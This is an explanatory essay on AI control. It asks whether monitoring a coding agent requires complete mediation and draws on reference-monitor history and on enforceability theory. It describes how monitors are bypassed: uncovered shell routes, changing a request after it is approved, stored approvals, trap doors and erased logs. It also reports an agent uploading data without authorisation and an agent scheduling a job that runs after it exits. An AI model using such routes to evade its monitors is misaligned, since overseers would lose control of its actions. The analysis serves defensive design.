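# Does AI control require complete mediation of every agent action?

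## What it means to check every action of an agent

An AI agent is a language model together with a program, called the harness, that lets it act through tools. The model produces only text. The harness looks in that text for tool calls, which are structured requests to run a tool, such as "write this file" or "run this command". It then runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. The programming assistants Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI all follow this pattern, as Zheng, Yu and colleagues note in *AgentSight* (2025).

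A monitor is any component that observes an agent's actions, whether or not it can stop them. Some monitors hold each action until they approve or reject it, while others receive a record as the action goes ahead. In computer security, the strictest arrangement is called complete mediation, in which a monitor checks every access to a protected resource, by every route. We have to define what counts as an action before we can ask whether agents need complete mediation.

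The running example is a coding agent with a source code repository, a shell (a tool that runs any command the model writes) and a mailbox. The repository includes a secrets file, which contains passwords and access keys. The agent may read this file because some tests need the keys, and it may send mail because it reports to a team. Its operator has set one policy, which is that the agent must not send anything after reading the secrets file.

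### One request at four levels

Suppose a user asks an agent to run the tests and email a summary. The model first outputs a few lines about its plan, then a request to run a reporting script already in the repository. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. At the level of the tool call, the harness reads the request and starts the script in the shell. The harness's log now contains only the command, and whatever the script prints will be added later.

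The script cannot open a file or a network connection on its own. It has to request each one from the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system call. *TraceLib* (2026), a paper on testing web software, describes system calls as a controlled gateway between ordinary programs and the kernel. Here the script makes system calls to start the test runner, open hundreds of source files, open the secrets file (one test needs a key to log in to a service), connect to a mail server and send it a few kilobytes. The last level is the effect, a change outside the agent. In this case, a message arrives in the team's inboxes, and nobody can recall it.

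That run broke the policy by reading the secrets file and then sending something, all inside a single tool call. A monitor that inspects tool calls could have blocked it only before the script started, and the command's text gave no sign of either action.

This gap between a command and its effects is common. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an agent runs a helper script, the agent's own record shows one command and none of the files, hosts or processes that the script touches. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the shell tool comes with a notice telling the model that the harness does not track which files a command changed. The notice also lists commands that run without a prompt for approval, including the standard command for printing a file. With those settings, the agent could presumably print the secrets file without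 any human being told. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that shell calls, along with read and edit calls, dominate coding tasks. One shell call often bundles several commands, and *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) reports a median of 4 per call in one setting and 1.5 in another.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a monitor that rules on system calls before the kernel carries them out. Joos and Pradel ran it with an agent that fixes real bugs in open-source software, limited to 40 rounds of model output per task. The monitor made an average of 28,167 decisions per task, or at least 700 per round. The total number of system calls must be higher, because the monitor handled only those that concern files, programs, processes and the network. The number also varies greatly between rounds, and a single command that runs a large test suite probably accounts for thousands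 of system calls.

An operator who checks a few dozen tool calls and an operator who checks 28,000 system calls can both claim to check every action. The claim means little unless they specify the level at which actions are counted. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts a gateway for tool calls inside an operating-system kernel. An early version claimed to mediate 100% of 123 paths from agent to system, but a later count found 59 paths, only 43 of them with a check, and the author withdrew the claim. The gateway still mediates every tool call, but six paths at the level of system calls have no gate.

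Monitoring an agent at a lower level, such as system calls instead of tool calls, misses less, but the results are harder to interpret. Joos and Pradel explain that a system call that opens a network connection shows an address and a port, but the content is usually encrypted, so installing a software package looks the same as sending stolen data to an attacker. A tool call at least includes a stated purpose.

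The policy is about effects, which are hard to list in advance. "Send" surely covers mail, but it ought to cover uploads too. Bühler and colleagues recount one of the cases that OpenAI began disclosing in September 2026, in which an agent that already had the right data uploaded it without authorisation to a public text-sharing site, because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. Some effects are delayed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds a job to the system's schedule and exits. An hour later the scheduler, which is not part of the agent, starts a program that opens a network connection.

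Monitor designs leave out one kind of sending on purpose: the agent's requests to its model. Whatever the agent reads goes into its next request, usually to another company's servers, so the example policy, taken literally, would halt the agent one step after it read the file. Joos and Pradel avoid this by trusting the model provider, and so do Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) in *Kairos*, a monitor at the edge of the virtual machine in which the agent runs. The operator of the coding agent has to make the same exception and should write it down.

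### The standard from 1972 and 1975

The strict standard comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, took as the main threat a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who uses programming to get round the controls. The proposed defence was a reference monitor, which compares every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

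- Nobody can tamper with it. Otherwise its verdicts are worth nothing.
- The system always invokes it. If some programs run without the check, they count as part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. Anderson applied this to the operating system as well.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works correctly and that the system always invokes it.

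These conditions are demanding, and the commercial systems of the time did not meet them. They apply to agents almost unchanged. A monitor whose rules are in a file that the agent's shell can write to fails the tampering condition. By Anderson's reasoning, a harness that lets certain commands run without a check makes those commands part of its security mechanism, so someone has to verify them. The size requirement is a problem for the many new monitors that use a language model as the judge, since no set of tests can cover everything the model might read.

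In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave complete mediation its usual wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They wrote that the check has to work during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Identifying the source is difficult with agents, because a command runs with the user's authority whether it stems from the user's task or from a web page that the agent has just read.

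Saltzer and Schroeder also advised scepticism towards proposals to save time by storing the result of a check and reusing it, because if the authority changes, the system must update every stored result. Designers have a much stronger reason to reuse results when the judge is a language model. Joos and Pradel calculated that without standing rules and stored decisions, their judge would have to rule 28,164 times per task, which would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13. With them, it ruled 7.8 times on average, which took 25 seconds and cost less than half a cent. Stored decisions weakened security only slightly in their tests, wrongly letting through 2 of 340 attacks. In one of these, the judge had approved a harmless read and extended the approval to a whole directory tree that also contained the attack's target.

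The coding agent's policy is a worse case for stored approvals because the agent's authority changes during the task. The agent may email the team until it opens the secrets file, but not afterward. A monitor that stored the earlier approval would keep applying it. *Agenra* (2026) instead checks each tool call against the current state of the task and uses up the approval before the tool runs. Saltzer and Schroeder called the general problem confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure it cannot release them.

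Complete mediation lets a monitor stop an action, but it does not ensure that the monitor decides correctly. In Joos and Pradel's tests, the monitor ruled on system calls before they took effect, yet 36 of the 340 attacks succeeded, mostly because the step in question, such as reading a configuration file, did not look harmful by itself.

AI control is a branch of AI safety research on safety measures that hold even if the model works against them. Researchers treat a given model as possibly hostile because nobody can yet rule this out.

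Anderson's malicious user served much the same purpose, and Anderson preferred the term partly because it avoids futile arguments over a person's motives. Saltzer and Schroeder added that a mechanism that prevents mistakes is useful, but has little value as protection if users can deliberately bypass it. Hempel and colleagues design for an agent that may be fully adversarial and may try to mislead the monitor about the purpose of an action. They guarantee that, even with such an agent, no effect leaves the virtual machine except through the monitor. They measure, but do not guarantee, whether the monitor then releases the right effects.

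### Three questions behind "hook or proxy"

Choosing a monitor involves three questions that are better considered separately, but practitioners often combine them into a single choice between hooks and proxies. A hook is a point where the harness calls outside code before or after an action, and a blocking hook makes the action wait for the answer. An inline proxy is a separate process that a request must pass through to reach its target.

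A monitor can control an action only if the action waits for the monitor's decision. Blocking hooks and inline proxies make it wait. Telemetry sends records to an observer while the actions proceed, so the monitor can observe them but not control them. Reacting quickly is a poor substitute. Joos and Pradel tested an earlier system, AgentSentinel, which watches events on the machine and kills the process behind any event that a language model judges unsafe. In 24 attacks the full damage occurred anyway, and in 37 more some of it did. One of the attacks used a tool that advertised itself as a checker of code changes but also deleted a system file. AgentSentinel correctly judged the deletion unsafe, but the file was already gone. The agent does not necessarily have to wait, as long as the effect of its action does. Hempel and colleagues hold a doubtful file change at the boundary while the agent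 continues as if the change had gone through.

Which actions a monitor covers depends on what calls it. The harness calls a hook, so the hook covers only what the harness handles, which is tool calls. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single shell command escapes this kind of monitoring. Hempel and colleagues treat complete mediation at the tool level as an assumption about how the agent is deployed, not something the mechanism itself provides. In AgentBouncer, the kernel suspends the system call and passes it to the monitor, whichever program made it. Monitoring system calls does not always mean pausing them, however. AgentSpy also works at this level and would record the reporting script opening the secrets file, but it would not pause the script.

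Checking every action includes checking every route to the same effect. The coding agent has a mailbox tool, and a blocking hook on that tool can hold back every message sent through it. But the shell can also send mail, and so can any script the shell starts. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a design in which protected operations require a valid permit, and it tests this problem. When there was a direct path beside the normal one, the effect took place even though every check on the normal path worked correctly. The paper recommends listing the kinds of effect that need protection and routing every interface that can produce them through the same check. Joos and Pradel do this for network traffic with a system-call rule that refuses all connections except those to their proxy or to the machine itself.

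| Monitor | Does the action wait? | Who calls the monitor? | Is there another route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking hook | Yes | The harness, before it runs a tool | Usually yes: whatever a permitted command does once it is running |
| Telemetry | No | The harness, or probes in the kernel | Yes, wherever there is no probe; an action there leaves no record |
| Inline proxy | Yes | The program that sends the request | Yes, unless something blocks every connection that avoids the proxy |

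The last column depends more on how the monitor is installed than on its type. A proxy that the agent's settings merely point to can run the same code as one behind a rule that blocks all other connections, but only the second can stop a script that connects directly. Even the second proxy could not enforce the coding agent's policy by itself. The agent opens the secrets file without using the network, so the proxy cannot distinguish a message sent before the read from one sent after it. Either another monitor has to report the read to the proxy in time, or the proxy has to block all mail from the start.

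## How security kernels and operating-system checks were bypassed

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon needed a shared computer of the kind Anderson had studied. Without one, the Air Force had to dedicate each machine to a single clearance level, which one of its panels thought might cost an extra $100 million a year. The main candidate was Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had made security a primary goal since 1965. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, broke into it and reported the results in 1974. In their 2002 paper, *Thirty Years Later*, they concluded that Multics had still been more secure than the systems on sale that year.

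### The attack on Multics

Karger and Schell bought ordinary computer time at MIT and at a Honeywell site, and used no privileged accounts. They worked mainly on the Honeywell 645 computer and made a preliminary study of its successor, the 6180. The Multics operating system sorts programs into rings of decreasing privilege. Its core, the supervisor, runs in ring 0, and ordinary programs must call it through fixed entry points to use a protected service.

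Several flaws, including one in the processor, let a program reach data without a valid check. Karger and Schell ran a test program for about 1,100 hours to see whether the hardware ever failed to enforce access rights. They saw no random failures, but they found that one instruction could, in certain circumstances, read or write data without any permission check.

Another flaw was in how the supervisor checked addresses. A program that calls the supervisor usually passes it an address to read from or write to. The supervisor has to confirm that the caller has a right to that address, because otherwise it uses its own, much greater rights. The 645 had no hardware for rings, so a software routine did this check, and it mishandled one form of address. The developers had also let a privileged routine run outside the supervisor to save time, so ordinary programs could call it with inputs it could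 not handle safely.

The 6180 implemented the rings in hardware. Its processor checked each address against the rights of the program that had supplied it, so the supervisor no longer relied on a software routine to make that check. Karger and Schell still found errors in the supervisor on the new machine. Even hardware that always enforces access rights can give the wrong result if software has set those rights incorrectly.

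Karger and Schell later judged that none of these flaws mattered as much as subversion, in which an attacker alters the protection mechanism itself. To show that this was practical, they planted a trap door, a hidden change that opens the system to anyone who knows how to activate it. They put it in the routine that sets which rings may use a piece of data, in the copy of Multics at MIT on which developers prepared new versions. Honeywell then delivered it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. The 1974 report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error. Karger and Schell had made it harmless, though changing one instruction would have made it dangerous.

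A vendor can repair an ordinary flaw once somebody reports it, but a trap door may never be found, because its author can make it respond only to a secret key that no tester would enter by chance. Karger and Schell therefore call testing by friendly hackers useless against trap doors, though they accept that it finds other flaws. Recompiling the system from source code may not remove a trap door. Their 1974 report described a compiler that inserts one into the operating system and reinserts its own hidden code whenever it compiles itself. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, later built such a compiler and described it in a 1984 award lecture.

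Subversion defeats even a monitor that checks every access, because the attacker controls the result of the check. The attacker can also tamper with records. Multics recorded when each file was last changed, and Karger and Schell erased that evidence after installing their code. They had rehearsed on a duplicate machine, so an intrusion detector would have had only one anomaly to detect and would have had to react before the evidence disappeared.

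Honeywell had declined to improve Multics, saying it was already secure enough, and the Air Force commissioned the attack partly to show otherwise. The company then added access rules for classified data and, unusually, shipped them to every customer, so application developers had to make their programs work under those rules. Karger and Schell still thought the improved system was suitable only for a fairly benign, closed environment. For more open environments, they wanted Multics rebuilt around a small, verifiable core. The ring 0 supervisor of 1973 took up about 628 kilobytes, which was very large for the time. A project to build the smaller core began, but in August 1976 the Air Force ordered its computer security work to stop.

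### Security kernels and the programs they exempted

The small core that Karger and Schell wanted is called a security kernel. It is an attempt to build Anderson's reference monitor by putting all of an operating system's security decisions into one program, which runs directly on the hardware, beneath all other software. *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (Walker, 1980) lists the main projects. The research organisation MITRE and the University of California, Los Angeles, had each worked on a kernel-based prototype of Unix. Ford Aerospace was developing a production version, the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS), and another company had demonstrated a kernel for an IBM system in October 1979. These projects were all attractive because, if the kernel checks every access and does so correctly, nobody has to trust the rest of the software.

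The hardware could undermine this argument. On many computers, devices such as disks read and write main memory directly, bypassing the processor's access checks. Walker explains that on the PDP-11, which KSOS ran on, all the programs that handle devices therefore had to be trusted and included in the kernel. That prevents the bypass but makes the kernel larger and harder to verify. Honeywell instead modified one of its minicomputers so that the hardware checked a device's access to memory like any other access, and the device programs could stay outside the kernel.

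Useful programs that could not obey the kernel's rules were a harder problem. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) uses printing as an example. Military kernels let information flow from lower to higher classifications but not the reverse, so a program running at a high level could not change anything at a lower one. The program that manages the print queue must read files at every level, so it runs at the highest. After printing a file, it must delete the queued copy, which usually has a lower classification, and the rule forbids that. Designers solved the problem by making the print program a "trusted process", exempt from the rule. KSOS also exempted its backup programs and parts of its network software.

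Each exemption meant that the kernel alone no longer controlled users' access to data. Someone had to prove that the exempt program did not abuse its privileges and that no other program could take them over. Rushby complained that the mathematical models of the time did not define what such a proof should establish, so there was little justification for calling these systems verified.

The worst case was the ACCAT Guard, a system for passing messages between a highly classified computer and a less classified one. Messages could pass freely up to the more classified computer, but a security officer had to approve each message going down. Its builders based it on the KSOS kernel, which permits only upward flow. Every downward message therefore depended on trusted processes designed to bypass the kernel, and verifying them took far more resources than planned. Because of such difficulties,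 Rushby and Randell (1983) rejected the use of a kernel as the sole security mechanism in a general-purpose system, though they did not reject security kernels altogether.

### Rushby's separation kernel

Rushby proposed to remove the need for exemptions by taking the security policy out of the kernel. The designer starts by imagining that each part of the system runs on its own computer, with cables only between the parts that need to communicate. For example, one computer stores files and another prints them, and each has rules suited to its job. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on a single machine by giving each part an isolated virtual machine and providing the permitted channels. The kernel itself does not use security classifications. If the print program needs a special service from the file program, such as deleting queued files, the designer can specify that service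 exactly instead of exempting the print program from a general rule.

Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a public network. One component, called red, receives the readable message, and another, called black, sends the encrypted version. Red also has to tell black where to send each message, so a second channel between them bypasses the encryption. Red is too complex to verify, and it could leak readable text through that channel. The design therefore places a small program, the censor, in the channel to check that everything passing through looks like legitimate addressing information. The censor is the only software that has to be trusted with this task, provided that red and black have no other way to communicate. Red could still leak some information through valid-looking addresses, and Rushby says only that a simple censor can reduce this to an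 acceptable level.

The kernel must guarantee that components can communicate only through the permitted channels. Proving this directly is awkward, so Rushby cuts those channels first. A software channel is an object that one component writes and another reads, and the designer cuts it by replacing it with two unconnected objects, one for each side. If the proof then shows that the components are completely isolated from each other, the channels that the designer cut were the only ones.

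The definition of isolation is short. Suppose that the machine is in state *s* and performs an operation for red, which leaves it in state *t*. Let R(*s*) be everything about the state that red can see, and B(*s*) everything that black can see. Two conditions must hold:

- R(*t*) is the state that red would have reached from R(*s*) on a private computer.
- B(*t*) = B(*s*), so black sees no change.

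Four more conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation. One requires that a device belonging to another component cannot change the state visible to red. Rushby considered this an important advantage over the established methods, which ignored interrupts, the signals devices send to make the processor respond.

A British military research establishment had already built a kernel of this kind. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory and banned direct memory access. It could be so simple because it ran a small, fixed set of programs, each with its own devices, and did not schedule them. A general-purpose system cannot easily accept those limits. The design also leaves the difficult decisions to components like the censor, which someone still has to specify and verify. Rushby acknowledged this and argued that the same interactions exist in a conventional kernel, where they are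 harder to see.

### Monitors that intercepted system calls

Most organisations continued to use ordinary operating systems with large, unverified kernels. Researchers who wanted stronger controls on these systems tried intercepting system calls so that a monitor could approve or reject each one. The easiest place to intercept them is the standard library through which programs normally make their calls. Jain points out in *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* that this is unsuitable for security because a program can bypass the library and make system calls directly.

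Later tools closed this route by intercepting calls in the kernel. In one of them, Janus, a small addition to the Linux kernel paused each sensitive call while a separate program decided whether to allow it. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the mistakes made while building Janus.

Some bypasses came from copying information that the kernel already had. The Janus sandbox needed to know a network connection's type to decide whether a program could use it. Janus kept its own record of types instead of querying the kernel, and that record missed one way a program can rearrange its connections. A program could therefore get approval for a type that the policy prohibited. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and others had reviewed it, but the error survived for several years until a rewrite exposed it. The fix was to query the kernel each time.

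Janus also illustrates how many routes can lead to the same resource. A monitor may check every request to open a file but overlook the file that the system writes when a program crashes. One program can pass an open file to another that was not allowed to open it, and a background service outside the monitor's control may fetch information for a program. Garfinkel advises identifying every route to a resource, including those that need two programs to cooperate. This is hard for an interface as complicated as Unix's, and nothing in the tool itself can confirm that every route has been found.

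The most persistent problem was that a request could change after the monitor had approved it. A file name may refer to one file when the monitor checks it and to another when the kernel opens it. Garfinkel considers three successive rules that restrict symbolic links (file names that point to other files) to prevent this. All three fail because a program can get the same result by renaming a directory or using a link earlier in the path. More careful checking does not help as long as the name can refer to a different file afterwards.

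A monitor could do harm even by correctly refusing a request. Some programs start with full administrative rights and then ask the kernel to remove them. Garfinkel found that several common programs do not check whether this worked, so if the monitor refuses the request, they keep running with full rights. It is safer to either allow such requests or stop the whole program.

### When the approved request is not the one that runs

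In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson measured how serious the gap between check and use was. When a program makes a system call, it passes simple values, such as numbers, directly to the kernel. Longer values, such as file names and network addresses, stay in the program's own memory, and the call includes only their location. The monitor reads that memory to make its decision, and the kernel reads it again to carry out the call. If another part of the program changes the memory between the two reads, the kernel carries out a request that the monitor never checked.

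Watson attacked three tools that had this weakness and broke the protections of all three. One was the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, which came with 23 small monitors for Unix systems, 16 of which had at least one such vulnerability. The other seven included one that counted system calls and one that refused all privileged operations. They relied on the number of the call or on the kernel's record of the program's rights, and the program could not change either in time.

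Watson's attacks succeeded every time against both the toolkit and another tool, Systrace, even though the gap could be much longer in Systrace. In the toolkit, the gap was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or at most about five millionths of a second on Watson's machine. In Systrace, where a separate program made the decisions, it could exceed 430,000 cycles. A faster monitor therefore wouldn't solve the problem. If a monitor waits seconds for a language model's decision, it is even more important to make the request unchangeable before the model judges it.

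Watson used the same weakness to make two of the tools log a different command from the one that ran. An operator reading those logs would have found an entry for every command, but some of the entries would have been false.

These monitors ran in the path of every system call and, at least in part, inside the protected kernel, so they seemed to satisfy Anderson's conditions. Watson calls this deceptive because, although they were always invoked, they checked their own copy of the request.

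Several remedies keep the monitor where it is and try to stop the request from changing. Janus copied the longer values into kernel memory and had the kernel use the copy. This took about a quarter of the code in its kernel component, and Janus still did not support programs with several threads, which run at the same time and share memory. Another approach makes the program's memory read-only during the call, but this can disrupt legitimate programs that store other data nearby. Watson also found errors in the tool that had tried it. A cleaner design sends the whole request as a single message, so that the monitor and the kernel work from the same values. Watson preferred to move the check into the kernel, to the point where the kernel uses the object, and to lock the object until the operation is finished.

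Systrace had shipped with the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers later wrote that they never managed to make it mandatory. OpenBSD slides list one success, a sandbox that lasted about ten years and covered the part of a remote-login program that runs before the user logs in. Interception remains in use, and *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) still proposes solutions to its pitfalls.

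### Missing checks inside the Linux kernel

The Linux Security Modules framework, which developers were preparing for inclusion in the Linux kernel in 2002, checks operations inside the kernel. It places hooks throughout the kernel's source code, just before sensitive operations. Each hook calls a security module, which can refuse the operation. The hook receives the same object that the kernel is about to use, which should prevent the substitutions that defeated system-call monitors.

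Placing authorization hooks inside the kernel makes it less certain that they cover every sensitive operation, as *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) explains. Every request from a program has to enter the kernel through a system call, so that boundary is an obvious place for a monitor. Inside the kernel, no location is equally obvious because any function may access sensitive data, and the developers had to decide by hand where each hook should go.

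The same three researchers developed two ways of checking the developers' work. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002), Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger examined the source code without running it. They labelled every variable of twelve kernel data types, including files, network sockets and shared memory, as "unchecked". Passing through a hook changed the label to "checked". Functions that perform sensitive operations accepted only checked variables, so the tool reported an error whenever a variable could reach such a function without passing through a hook.

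This analysis revealed several potential vulnerabilities, and Zhang and colleagues showed that one of them was exploitable. The hook approved a file, but a later function looked the file up again by its number instead of using the approved object, and by then the number could refer to a different file. Moving the check into the kernel had therefore not prevented a change between check and use. The researchers published a fix, which later versions of the kernel included.

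Edwards and colleagues recorded what the kernel did as it ran. They assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so if the same operation, in the same system call with the same inputs, passed a hook on one path but not on another, there was probably a mistake. They found three errors in the placement of file-system hooks, which the developers fixed, and a fourth anomaly that led to considerable discussion.

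The small number of confirmed errors is encouraging, but neither method could show that no others remained. Tests on a running kernel cover only the paths they exercise. The source-code analysis covered many more, but it left out global variables, which made up less than 2% of the protected objects, and it assumed that programs could reach sensitive data only through the twelve types. It also distinguished complete mediation from complete authorisation, which requires the right check before each operation. For example, a hook that checks whether a program may read a file does not protect an operation that writes to it.

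Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002) also warn, in *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, that developers who change the kernel for unrelated reasons may introduce new gaps in coverage without noticing. A claim of complete mediation therefore applies to one version of a system, and someone has to check it again when the code changes.

### The recurring gaps and the seL4 proof

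Four kinds of gap account for most of these failures.

| Gap | Examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An uncovered route | The unchecked instruction on the 645; devices with direct access to memory; missing Linux hooks | Put the check where all routes meet, or list the routes and recheck the list after every change |
| A change between check and use | File names and addresses that a program alters after approval | Check and use the same protected copy, or lock the object |
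| An exempt program | The print and backup programs of KSOS | Give each program only the rights its task needs, and verify it separately |
| A monitor that someone can alter | The Multics trap door; the erased modification times | Protect the monitor's code, its records and the tools that build it |

Some failures do not fit the table, because the check ran but gave the wrong result. The Janus notes on network connections describe one example. Anderson's safeguard against such errors was a monitor small enough to verify.

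In 2009, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the C code of a small general-purpose kernel behaves only as its formal specification allows. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and a computer checked every step of the proof. Walker's 1980 survey had rated the specification and its translation into program code as the two riskiest areas. The seL4 proof removes the risk of a mistake in the translation. Later proofs showed that the specification enforces access rights, provided the system's designers set those rights up properly.

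The original proof assumes that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware all work correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The hardware assumption extends to devices with direct memory access, which designers must either trust or restrict with additional hardware. The proofs also don't cover information leaks through timing, such as when one program can tell from a delay what another is doing.

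Within these assumptions, seL4 can guarantee that a program accesses only the objects it holds rights to. This is enough, for example, to force all of a program's network traffic through a separate monitor. But the kernel treats the monitor as an ordinary program, and the kernel's proof does not cover it. If the monitor approves a message it should have stopped, seL4 will still be working correctly when it delivers that message.

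## What a monitor can guarantee when it controls only some actions

Given the failures of Multics, Janus and the Linux hooks, an operator can rarely be sure that a monitor covers every route. The monitor may be able to stop some actions, only watch others and miss the rest. Computer scientists have worked out the exact conditions under which such a monitor can still guarantee a policy, and these depend on the policy as much as on the monitor. The coding agent's policy, which forbids sending anything after reading the secrets file, is almost the same as an example in the paper that started this line of research.

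### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would violate a policy. Security kernels, reference monitors and firewalls are examples. These monitors have information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or what it would have done with different input.

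A trace is the sequence of steps in one run of a program. For the coding agent, we need only three kinds of step: *read* (opening the secrets file), *send* and *other*. The trace "send, read, other" complies with the policy, but "read, other, send" violates it.

Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- It judges each trace on its own, whatever other traces the program might produce.
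- Once a trace violates it, no later step can repair the violation. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation through in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- Every violation is complete after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to halt the program at some definite point.

A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, which computer scientists usually paraphrase as "nothing bad ever happens". More exactly, the set *P* of compliant traces is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace in *P*.

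A rule that the agent must eventually report to its team is not a safety property. An agent that hasn't reported yet could still do so in its next step, so no finite trace breaks the rule for good. Halting the agent would only prevent the report. In Schneider's example of an online seller, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering once a customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

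Many agent monitors refuse a tool call and let the agent try something else, rather than halting the agent. Schneider also considered this option and found that it doesn't expand the set of enforceable policies.

To enforce a safety property, the monitor runs an automaton alongside the program and halts the program if it attempts a step that the automaton does not accept. For "no send after a read", the automaton has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it accepts every step. A read moves it to "file read", where it accepts every step except a send.

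The monitor has to store only one bit, and it can ignore any step that would leave the automaton in the same state. For example, it doesn't need a record of the hundreds of source files that a test run opens. But a filter then has to pick out the steps that would change the state, and Schneider warns that a program able to corrupt this filter can defeat the monitor.

However, not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider's method also assumes that the program cannot alter the automaton and that the automaton's input is correct and complete. Complete mediation is one way to ensure the latter. The definition of a send must include every way of sending a message, some of which may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The same applies to reads.

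Another assumption is that the monitor can stop the steps that would break the policy. Schneider shows how this can fail with a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since a wait that has lasted too long can never become acceptable again. But halting the program does not stop the clock, so no monitor of this kind can enforce the rule. A monitor could enforce a limit counted in program steps instead of seconds, because halting the program stops the steps.

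### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

A monitor cannot prevent clock ticks, and most monitors can only observe an administrator changing someone's permissions. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore divides actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it can see but not prevent. The monitor halts the system before a controllable action can violate the policy, but it can only detect a violation by an only-observable action.

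This division calls for a stricter kind of safety property. Let *P* again be the set of compliant traces, *U* the set of traces that can occur at all, and *O* the set of only-observable actions. *P* is a safety property with respect to *U* and *O* if every trace in *U* that violates *P* has a finite beginning with two features:

- It does not end in an action from *O*.
- No continuation of it belongs to both *P* and *U*.

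The monitor must be able to stop the action that makes a violation final. Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce *P*, meaning stop every violation without interfering with any compliant run, if and only if three conditions hold: *P* is a safety property in this sense, a computer can decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one, and the empty trace complies. They assume that a computer can also decide which finite traces can occur.

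A monitor must accept every only-observable action, so the first action it rejects must be controllable. It must also never reject a trace that could still turn out to be compliant. Any enforceable policy therefore has both features. Conversely, if a policy has both, a monitor can enforce it by accepting exactly the finite traces that are beginnings of compliant ones. It never needs to reject an only-observable action, because such an action cannot turn an acceptable trace into an unacceptable one.

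One example in the paper is a login policy that forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent failures or stop the clock, but it can enforce the policy because only a login can violate it and the monitor can block logins. When it detects a failure, it blocks all logins until it has counted enough clock ticks.

The delivery policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After a request and three ticks, the trace still complies because the delivery could come at any moment, so the monitor must accept it. The next event may be a fourth tick, which the monitor cannot prevent and which breaks the policy. Halting the system earlier would not help, since the clock would continue and the delivery would never come.

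A monitor that can read a clock and block messages can limit an agent to ten messages an hour, but blocking actions alone cannot make the agent answer its user within an hour.

Whether a policy is enforceable can depend on how much the monitor controls. Basin and colleagues describe a system that must respond to any failure by undoing its previous actions in reverse order before it continues. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could halt the system just before a second failure, but not if it can only observe failures, because a second failure may interrupt the undoing.

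An operator can check whether some policies are enforceable before deploying an agent. If a finite automaton describes the policy and has only one possible move for each action, the operator can look for a state the system can reach where an action that the monitor can observe but not prevent leads to a violation. If such a state exists, the policy is not enforceable. The check is possible for every policy that a finite automaton can describe, although it may take very long for large ones. Basin and colleagues proved that no general procedure can check enforceability for some richer kinds of policy, including those that need a stack to remember what to undo.

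### The secrets-file policy in four situations

In the best case, the monitor sees every read and controls every send. For example, the kernel might notify the monitor each time a program opens the secrets file, and hand over the data only after the monitor has received the notice. A gateway might then send each outgoing message only if the monitor approves it. The monitor cannot refuse a read, but only a send can violate the policy, so the policy is enforceable for the same reason as the login policy. The monitor must still see every read, including one through a copy of the file or through another program that already has it open.

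The agent might also have a second way to send, in which a script it starts connects directly to an outside server and a probe in the kernel reports the connection without delaying it. After a read, the trace still complies with the policy, but a direct send would violate it, and the monitor could observe that send but not prevent it. By the theorem, the policy is then no longer enforceable, even if the gateway works perfectly. The gateway still enforces the weaker policy that no message leaves through it after a read.

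A hook that blocks tool calls has the same problem with the reporting script. Once the script is running, its reads and sends are only-observable at best. The hook could guarantee the policy by refusing every command that might lead to both a read and a send, but it would then probably refuse most test runs.

The operator can fix this by making the direct route controllable or by closing it. A rule that refuses all connections except those to the gateway removes direct sends from *U*, the set of traces that can occur, so the unchanged monitor can enforce the policy again. If the monitor can refuse reads, it can instead enforce a stricter policy that bars the agent from reading the secrets file. As Schneider points out, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but it may block acceptable runs. Here, the tests that need the keys would fail.

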